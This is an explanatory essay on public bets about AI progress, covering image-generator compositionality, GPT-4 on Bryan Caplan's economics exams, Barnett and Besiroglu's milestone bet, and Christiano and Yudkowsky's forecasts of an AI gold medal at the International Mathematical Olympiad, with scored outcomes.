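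In January 2024, Chen's team at Surge AI made ten images per prompt with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next generator, and ten with Midjourney, a popular rival. Five raters judged them. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts, getting the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two out of ten. It nearly passed on the astronaut prompt too. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but someone who hadn't seen the prompt mistook the lipstick for a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth.

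The question therefore resolved as No. On that outcome, a 90% forecast of Yes gets a Brier score of 0.81, and a 62% forecast gets 0.38. Chen's judging, which some market users called too strict, can't explain the whole miss. DALL-E 3 never drew a bell anywhere near the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth, and it needed at least one more success to reach three passes. Even after this result, Chen was confident that AI would win the bet by 2025.

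Alexander's own forecast failed at the same time. In June 2022 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and solved all these problems. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 within that time, but it passed only two of the five prompts.

### The win in June 2025

In December 2024 someone posted results from Imagen 3, a later Google model. Alexander counted three passes. The llama finally had a bell on its tail, but the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. Another reader tried the prompts on Imagen 3 and reported in the original thread on Astral Codex Ten that it got every one right except the raven. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

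On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on ChatGPT's 4o model, and all five pictures were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's overall yellow tint.

| Scene | Imagen, 2022, Alexander's grading | Imagen, 2022, raters' grading | DALL-E 3, January 2024, correct images | Imagen 3, December 2024, Alexander's grading | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
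|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| Cat in top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Llama with bell | Pass | Split 5–5 | 0 of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer with ball | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 | Pass | Pass |

4o didn't need the ten attempts, because it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. A program that drew each scene correctly half the time would do that only about 3% of the time, so 4o must have been fairly reliable on scenes like these.

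Alexander won the bet, but "a few months" was wrong by more than two years. He would probably have lost the bet he first offered, which covered only the raven prompt and had to be met before 2025, because Imagen 3 still failed that prompt in December 2024. Vitor's request for three successes out of five ended up helping Alexander.

Alexander won the bet, but the improvement only partly matched his expectations. OpenAI built 4o's image generation into the language model itself rather than just making DALL-E 2 larger. That fits his guess that better language processing would fix the errors, but fits less well with his prediction of a bigger, otherwise unchanged program.

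Vitor was wrong about the five prompts, because 4o drew them without being close to general AI. But he had called "truly solving" compositionality AI-complete, and five pictures may not show that 4o has done that.

### Whether 4o had mastered compositionality

Alexander opened his July 2025 Astral Codex Ten post by describing the bet as one that AI would "master image compositionality". He repeated his 2022 argument that better pattern-matching keeps solving the tasks that skeptics say need real understanding. He argued that understanding is pattern-matching at sufficient depth. By his account, AI had now passed another test set by people who still called it a "stochastic parrot", a system that only repeats likely combinations of words.

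The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the result showed mastery. He accused Alexander of proving a modest claim and then taking credit for a much larger one. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can add examples to fix any known failure. Marcus wanted to see success on prompts that nobody had discussed before.

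Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader tried two of Marcus's 2022 examples on ChatGPT, changing them slightly so that the program couldn't have memorized them. It drew a stack of colored blocks as described and put a horse on top of a cowboy. The reader wasn't certain which OpenAI model had made the pictures. Still, these successes make it unlikely that memorized prompts explain the whole improvement since DALL-E 2.

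Marcus then found a scene that 4o couldn't draw. He asked for a stage with five characters in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding up a bicycle with no wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Three more attempts produced similar errors. If 4o could draw the scene correctly half the time, it would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time.

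These results suggest that 4o could usually put ordinary objects into odd combinations but had trouble with objects that have missing or extra parts. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated several older tests that July, with some improvement. ChatGPT now drew a violin with no bridge, which it had got wrong all three times in November 2024. But when asked for a coffee cup with many holes, it drew one full of coffee, which would have poured out.

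The reader who tried the blocks argued that some of the remaining errors came from drawing, not language. ChatGPT nearly always drew watches showing ten past ten, whatever time the prompt gave. But when the reader asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write graphics code for a watch showing 3:20, the result was almost perfect. If this is right, the weakness had shifted from language to drawing since 2022, when Marcus showed that Imagen could draw the horse on the astronaut but misread the request. However, Marcus found that 4o also misdescribed its own faulty pictures, which a drawing problem alone wouldn't cause.

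Alexander had a fair complaint that the standard had been raised, since the 2025 counterexample was far more complicated than a horse on an astronaut. But Marcus had never accepted the five prompts as a test, and says he stayed out in 2022 because he thought it was "a stupid bet". Alexander's own claim had also grown to one of mastery. In June 2022 he had written on Astral Codex Ten only that he mostly expected "certain particular minor problems" with DALL-E to go away in the next update.

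Alexander's July post included a picture that 4o didn't get quite right. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared the failure to that of a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind, though he admitted he couldn't prove the comparison. He expected the problem to go away once AI systems could draw a picture in stages and check each stage against the prompt.

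Alexander and Marcus agreed that 4o failed when a prompt became complicated enough. They disagreed about whether that limit would keep rising or reflected a permanent defect. Giving each model one attempt at new prompts with three, six or twelve details would show how the limit changes from one model to the next. Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027 because of limits built into language models, and he invited Alexander to make another bet. He didn't define "easy", but he had found half a dozen failures in 4o in under an hour. A bet could use that rate as its threshold.

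## Two bets against fast progress, conceded years early

Alexander waited three years to win his bet on image generators. In two other bets from the same period, the people betting against fast progress conceded the argument within a year. GPT-4 helped change their minds in both cases, so the outcomes shouldn't count as independent evidence. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet against rapid progress in the first, in April 2022, and on it in the second, in January 2023.

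### Bryan Caplan's exam bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, often bets in public against claims he thinks are exaggerated. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he had won all 23 bets that had come due. "I'm almost always betting against drama," he explained, because the world usually goes on much as before. When he had won 21, he wrote on the economics website Econlib that a consistent run of wins is "almost all signal".

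The run is good evidence that betting against dramatic outcomes usually works, but it is weak evidence that Caplan can tell when it won't. If each of his bets had a 95% chance of success, he would expect to lose about one in twenty, yet he would still win 23 in a row about 31% of the time.

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 labor economics midterm. His friend and fellow economist Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already do better than most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan suspected that enthusiasts had been showing off only its best answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalls being amazed by the D, since ten years earlier no program could have produced coherent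 answers most of the time.

Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and he doubted that AI was an exception. He didn't say which technologies he had counted. A reader replied that anyone who doubts every new technology for this reason will be right 95% of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world.

The base rate was also a poor guide to this bet, because a technology can disappoint its investors and still pass an economics exam. The recent speed of language models' improvement on tests was better evidence of how they would do on Caplan's exams than the history of other inventions was.

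Barnett challenged Caplan to a bet, and they agreed on these terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects.
- The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it as he would grade a student.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six exams. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept, who can replace that exam with an older one.
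- If the arbiter excludes more than four exams, the bet is off.

The stakes were equal, which should have looked like a good deal to anyone who believed the 95% figure. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and Caplan wrote that the terms already compensated him for expected inflation. The bet relied heavily on trust, because Caplan writes and grades the exams. Barnett's protection was the right to appeal to the friend whose optimism had started the argument.

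### GPT-4 takes the midterms

Within three months, a reader named Collin Gray had run the fall 2022 exam through GPT-4. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. An A started at 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

GPT-4 did best when a question asked what someone had argued, and it got full marks on two questions about the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg. It did worst on a basic supply-and-demand question about a government that starts licensing car mechanics without changing the quality of their work. Mechanics' wages rise in this case because licensing reduces their number while demand stays the same. GPT-4 answered that wages might not rise, and Caplan gave it three points out of ten. If its scores on the Krugman and Landsburg questions had only matched its average on the other four true-or-false questions, its total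 would have been 63.5, still an A.

Barnett ran the exam separately and graded it himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. His total was 66, but his scores on individual questions were very different from Caplan's. On a question about the minimum wage, Barnett gave 8 points out of 20 and Caplan gave 17. On one about student loans, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, "true", in Barnett's run but answered "false" in Caplan's. These differences come partly from the grading and partly from randomness in the model's answers, so the similar totals are better evidence than any single answer. Still, 66 was close enough to the cutoff that Barnett wasn't yet sure GPT-4 could win the bet.

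Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it gets at least five A's out of six 11% of the time, so Caplan's own forecast implied about an 89% chance that he would win. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%, which corresponds to an AI that gets an A on about nine exams in ten.

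The change was fast partly because of when Caplan took his first sample. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 and spent the following months evaluating it. So the model that would get an A on his midterm already existed when he made the bet, but the public could only use its weaker predecessor.

### The contamination worry

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his answers, since he had blogged about the exam in January. Friends who knew the subject told him that the model had no new training data. He wasn't entirely satisfied, so he tried an exam that couldn't have been online.

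The new exam came from a course on economic problems and public policies that Caplan had never taught before, so no earlier versions existed. In April 2023 he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, where 50 was enough for an A. He compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he had touched Jesus's wounds.

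This is a good answer to the worry about memorized exam answers, but Caplan's other writing, which is all over the internet, could still have helped GPT-4. Two of the six questions asked how Caplan himself explains something, such as why liberal Californians move to conservative Texas. However, students also prepare by reading their professor's work, and GPT-4 got its only perfect score on a calculation about pandemic policy, where Caplan's opinions didn't matter.

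Some readers thought the grading was unfair. Caplan took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader saw this as a penalty for disagreeing with Caplan. If so, GPT-4 deserved a score higher than 74.

### Whether Caplan has lost

Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" and called GPT-4 a real exception to his rule, but said he wasn't conceding the bet. He still had a small chance of winning by luck, and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. In The Guardian, he called it "a reasonable forecast" that he would lose.

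He has therefore conceded the argument, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no public record that he has formally conceded the bet or paid. The Metaculus question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open in February 2025, though the median forecast had been January 2025. The Manifold page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on Barnett's other bet, also showed a 7% chance that Caplan would win this one.

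Caplan's waiting is consistent with his published oath, which Metaculus quotes: "When I lose a bet, I will admit defeat, pay promptly". Under the bet's terms, he loses only after an AI has taken six exams, and Barnett has until January 2029 to have an AI take them.

Caplan gave up less of his general view than the exam results might suggest. He told The Guardian that AI's economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had expected, but that he had expected very little, so they could be ten times as large and still not be huge. He pointed out that the telephone dates from the 1870s, but reliable calls to Europe took about 80 more years. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he again predicted that AI would take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. He has a second bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, on whether world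 output will exceed its previous peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. These bets test his claim about economic effects, which is what his base rate was about.

### The seven milestones

Nine months before the exam bet, Barnett was the skeptic. He and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, answered a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was badly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet at even odds that no more than one of them would happen by January 1, 2026. For a deadline of January 1, 2030, they wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favor.

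Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 on each version of the bet. Tomás B., a forum user, staked $500 against them on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against them on the 2030 version. To break even, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning the first bet but only a 25% chance of winning the second. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and had taken it because the odds were good.

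The 2026 offer was bolder than it looked. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening in time, there was about a 50% chance that two or more would happen. In practice they were correlated, which makes it more likely that either almost none or many of them happen. When the individual chances are low, this helps the side betting on "no more than one".

Some commenters also pointed out that a person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance needn't accept a bet that requires 75% confidence in two milestones. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should be much more confident about them. Others said that money in 2030 would be worthless to people who expected a catastrophe before then. They suggested that the skeptics pay first and collect later with interest if no catastrophe had happened. One commenter thought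 that even odds on these milestones by 2026 already implied short timelines. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy.

Readers' forecasts varied widely. One, who worked with robots, predicted that by 2030 AI would pass only one of the seven milestones, the one about large training runs. Another expected AI to pass all seven by 2024. Both have turned out to be wrong.

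### How Barnett changed his mind

Barnett's confidence started to fall within three months. The MATH benchmark consists of competition-style mathematics problems, and the best published score when he made the offer was 6.9%. In June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored over 50%. Barnett then put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate his expected gain from each bet was zero.

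Barnett also downloaded the MATH problems and found that many needed only routine substitution into a formula. Until then he had relied on descriptions of them as difficult competition questions. The 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2 whose creators hadn't tried the same training on anything larger. Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, rather than that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. A commenter replied that Minerva should still shorten his timelines, because it showed that existing models were more capable than anyone had measured. The commenter offered him a second bet with a replacement for MATH, but Barnett declined, saying that he had been too careless the first time.

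By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. In a later retrospective on the same page as the offer, he reviewed all seven milestones and criticized his judgment on six. The table compares his comments with what has happened since.

| Milestone | Barnett's comment in the retrospective | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years | Reported as met by 2025, although an average score doesn't show that every subject passed |
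| A single training run with over 10³⁰ calculations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Training compute was doubling every six months, which was fast enough | Unconfirmed, because companies seldom publish the cost of a run |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 |
| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each | Incorrect programs could pass its tests | Reported as met by 2025, but developers now mostly publish scores on newer tests |
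| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed | Met, with gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still thought he was right | Reported unmet in 2025, with no qualifying result known since |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Too low a bar, since most people drive much further in a lifetime | Reported unmet in 2025, with no qualifying result known since |

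The two mathematics milestones were enough to decide the 2026 bet about five months before the deadline. But the rules excluded any model that had trained on the test questions, and a commenter cited a 2024 paper as evidence that MATH had leaked into training data. Another commenter replied that the study had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder because problem writers usually choose numbers that work out neatly. Even if an arbiter had thrown out MATH, the skeptics would still have needed every other disputed milestone to fail.

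Barnett was less harsh on himself about the dishwasher than about the car, but neither milestone has been met. Meeting either one takes more than a good video. The robot's makers would have to show an error rate below 1%, under natural conditions and in no more than 120% of the time a person takes. Tesla would have to publish how often its software would make mistakes without a human driver to correct them, across the full range of roads and weather. Some of the delay may therefore reflect missing data, but nobody has shown that either system is good enough.

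### The two concessions

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he hadn't technically lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, and nobody had confirmed any of the other milestones.

People had nevertheless begun to claim victory. When the British government announced £900 million for a supercomputer, a commenter suggested that this might satisfy the billion-dollar milestone. Barnett pointed out that the milestone was for the cost of one training run, and that a supercomputer could train many models. He said he was considering paying early because he didn't look forward to years of such claims, and he thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

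Besiroglu did not concede until December 23, 2023. One of the winners accepted the early settlement on condition that he could return the money if the world turned out unexpectedly well. He promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research and later confirmed that both men had paid. Manifold kept running its market on the original terms, and in early 2025 the market probability that the skeptics would be right was 8% for 2026 and 2% for 2030.

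Barnett and Besiroglu gave up a small chance of winning by conceding early, but this made their record more useful to everyone else. Readers learned in 2023 that two skeptics had changed their minds, and why, instead of waiting until 2026 or 2030 for a formal result. Caplan's approach keeps his small chance of winning and leaves his official record without a loss.

### The mistakes they admitted

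Caplan and Barnett both treated a low score (a D from ChatGPT for Caplan, 6.9% on MATH for Barnett) as a measure of how hard the test was, when it showed only how one system had done. GPT-4 already existed when Caplan made his bet, and Minerva came out less than three months after Barnett made his.

They had made different mistakes before that. Caplan applied a general rule about technologies and gave too little weight to what people knew about AI. Barnett and Besiroglu studied AI trends professionally but didn't use that knowledge to check their list. On Manifold, Barnett named two errors. His timelines had been too long, and he hadn't noticed that "extrapolating past trends reveals that we are expected to lose" unless progress slowed down a lot. Extrapolating compute and benchmark scores would have favored the other side of his bet.

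This makes it hard to count the second bet as a win for trend extrapolators over skeptics. Barnett and Besiroglu were skeptical that AI would become dangerous soon, and they had no general objection to extrapolating trends. They chose benchmarks because people who otherwise disagreed could agree that AI would do well on them before it reached AGI. But the benchmarks couldn't settle whether AI would be extremely dangerous within seven years, which was the question in the original post.

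Extrapolation would have helped them less with the dishwasher and the car, because household robots and Tesla's software had nothing comparable to language models' years of published scores on standard tests. In his retrospective, Barnett overcorrected on the car. Having been too skeptical about four or five milestones, he concluded that the driving one had also been too easy, partly because the technology was "already quite good". The driving milestone has gone unmet for longer than the mathematics milestones he had thought were hard.

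After conceding, Barnett gave separate forecasts for the two questions that the basket had mixed together. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, he wrote, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant a radical transformation of human life, the date had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war or other setbacks could long delay the effects of very capable software, though he considered the mid-2030s the single most likely time for the transformation. A commenter thought he should change his forecasts much more, because the bet had been a test of the original warning and it had passed the test. Barnett replied that his basic model hadn't changed.

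The exam bet fits the first of those questions. Barnett took it one month after publishing his shorter timelines, so it is a fair test of his revised view. Besiroglu also changed sides, and in 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics.

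## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

An Olympiad gold medal was one of the seven milestones in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. Two months before their offer, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published probabilities for the same achievement. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought a gold by 2025 very unlikely. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also thought it unlikely, but at least twice as likely as Christiano did.

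### The contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for high school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They write proofs, which experts score from 0 to 7 points each, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. According to Epoch AI (2025), about the top 8% of contestants win gold. Winning gold took five complete solutions in seven of the ten contests before 2025 and four in the other three. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually the hardest.

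The IMO appealed to AI researchers because its problems are new every year, so a system finished before the contest can't have memorized the answers, and because nobody can pass by guessing. A group of researchers had already set up the IMO Grand Challenge for the first AI to win gold.

A medal is an unreliable measure of machine ability because human scores determine the cutoff, and people and programs find different problems hard. For example, a program can turn a geometry problem into pages of algebra and work through them, which few students have time to do.

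### The forecasts

The two men reached their numbers in an online discussion in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that an AI would meet the Grand Challenge by the end of 2025. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest, so he restated his forecast to cover only whether the technical capability would exist.

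After OpenAI announced a system that could prove some competition problems, Christiano (2022) recorded his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Neither man staked money. Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 IMO, at first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal cutoffs, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in one of them.

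Christiano also wrote a rule for choosing the hardest problem. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise it would be problem 6. Combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement, often need an original idea, while programs can sometimes solve algebra and geometry problems by long calculation.

He gave gold a higher probability because one of four contests might happen to have problems that suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition gave the 2015 IMO as an example. The five easiest problems that year included two in geometry that a program could solve by brute force, and a specialized system might have scored 35 points while being far from able to solve the final combinatorics problem.

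### What they disagreed about

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become extremely powerful eventually. Yudkowsky (2021) quotes a 2018 essay in which Christiano said they mainly disagreed about the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Christiano expected that period to be fairly smooth, with AI having large and growing economic effects. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change, with perhaps little visible economic effect beforehand.

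Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble turning their disagreement into a bet. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were likelier in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, including programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and an AI model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but he didn't expect the programmers' salaries either, and he thought a training run that expensive would come only after people had faced the main dangers of AI. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved before what Christiano called "the end of days".

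That left the Olympiad, which Christiano considered a poor test of the larger dispute. He called it "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He said automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and too few people had invested in it for it to be a good test of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

Still, he wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff would rise from 30% to about 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Both changes would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

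### The market and the 2024 silver medal

A reader of Christiano's post opened a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and considered the trade a bargain. The price was still far above both men's forecasts.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialized systems had solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved the other three. Their 28 points were enough for a silver medal, one point short of gold. The market price had jumped about 20 points when an online article, later retracted, reported the result early, and it jumped about 30 points when DeepMind made its announcement.

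AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed, but this did not count as solving the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. Problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. Its proof of problem 6 was also a long case-by-case analysis that Epoch AI said no human would ever want to read, which was the kind of mechanical success the rule was meant to exclude. The result would also have failed the time limit, because the systems took days over some problems.

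By early 2025 the price was above 80%, and traders were arguing about what would count. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one of them proposed giving the 2024 problems to a newer OpenAI model and settling the question at once. Christiano replied that only the 2025 contest now mattered, because the system had to exist before the contest it entered. He later posted detailed conditions:

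- The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- It had to submit one proof per problem, and only complete solutions would count.
- Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- A company could grade its own results if its conclusion looked defensible to him.

The price was still 82% in May but had fallen to 45% by July 12, three days before the contest. Some traders had doubted all along that AI could solve combinatorics problems or work within the time limit.

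### The 2025 gold medals

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to the company's announcement as quoted on Willison's blog. The contest's own coordinators graded Google's.

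Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he had thought a gold in 2025 "really unlikely". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved to yes. Several similar questions had stricter wording. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no because outsiders couldn't use either model before the contest. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a real-money market, with about $1 million in trades, on whether the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate AI Olympiad prize would declare a winner. Its "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent in late trading. In March 2025 the median forecast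 on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2026. Yudkowsky had noticed the problem with the open-source requirement in 2021 and avoided it by forecasting the technical capability.

Some mathematicians were wary of comparing the AI systems with students. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a Scientific American article by a mathematics professor, called the medals "unofficial". Terence Tao pointed out that a student who might not reliably win bronze could win gold if a team leader submitted only the best of several attempts. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. His objection about multiple attempts applies more to claims that AI had matched the students than to the 2022 forecasts, because Christiano's conditions allowed a system to generate many proofs and choose one itself.

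### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives each forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, and its log score, where higher is better.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, gold | 8% | Happened | 0.846 | −2.53 |
| Yudkowsky, gold | 16% | Happened | 0.706 | −1.83 |
| Manifold, gold, early 2022 | 40% | Happened | 0.360 | −0.92 |
| Manifold, gold, July 12, 2025 | 45% | Happened | 0.303 | −0.80 |
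| Christiano, hardest problem | 4% | Didn't happen | 0.0016 | −0.04 |

Yudkowsky's forecast of an AI gold medal scored better than Christiano's, but both scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. Early traders on Manifold also outscored both men, and the market's score had barely improved by the week of the contest, despite three more years of evidence.

The gold medal was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so a reader who began undecided between them should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano called this one bit of "epistemic credit", where a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. The 2-to-1 figure may be too high, since Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter said he would shift his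 trust by a factor of only about 1.05.

Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by giving a higher probability. Christiano invited him to publish a number above 16%, and when he didn't, Christiano treated his "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. A commenter who posted 30% got a Brier score of 0.49, having given the medal 3.75 times the probability that Christiano did.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem, since none of the systems solved problem 6 in 2025, but this doesn't make up for his loss on gold. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem to compare with Christiano's 4%. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, the outcome would have favored Christiano by only 96 to 92, so Christiano would have gained little credit.

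### How the two men read it

Christiano explained his forecast on Manifold before the contest. He thought he had first judged 2025 out of reach because people often overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are. Yudkowsky had also picked the Olympiad because they disagreed most about it, so Christiano was more likely to be wrong there than on a random question. But Christiano had corrected most of that error within a week, and he thought it only partly explained his low final forecast of 8%. The larger reason was that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is a fair defense of the forecast, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see progress that fast about one time in ten.

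His account of which problems AI would solve also held up. He had expected that systems might solve the easy problems, geometry, and some kinds of algebra and number theory, but he doubted that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The five problems solved in 2025 were an easy one in combinatorics, one in geometry, two in number theory and one in algebra, and the unsolved one was a hard combinatorics problem. The commenter's analysis of the 2015 contest had described almost the same outcome.

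Yudkowsky has said less. In the spring of 2025 he commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had been settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. As of October 2026 he appears not to have published such an account.

### How much the 2025 medals revealed

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI argued that the medals were weak evidence of new ability. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, with the hardest at about 50. He rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one 50. Epoch AI noted that only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think model solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad in May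 2025, and AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024. By this reasoning, the failure on the problem rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Models already available to the public also came fairly close. Given several attempts at each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on the two rated 15. Epoch AI still saw a gain in reliability, because the experimental models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

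The argument is stronger about the difficulty of the problems than about language models. In its preview of the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, and only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Both winning models solved problem 3, so the 5% outcome literally occurred, but Epoch AI was unimpressed because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. However, none of the publicly available models tested by the MathArena project had solved problem 1, the easiest for people, and the experimental models solved it with long stretches of algebra. The medals showed that language models could write proofs much better than a well-informed observer had expected a few weeks earlier.

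### The 2026 contest

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had solved all six problems at the IMO in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human help during the test and sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading.

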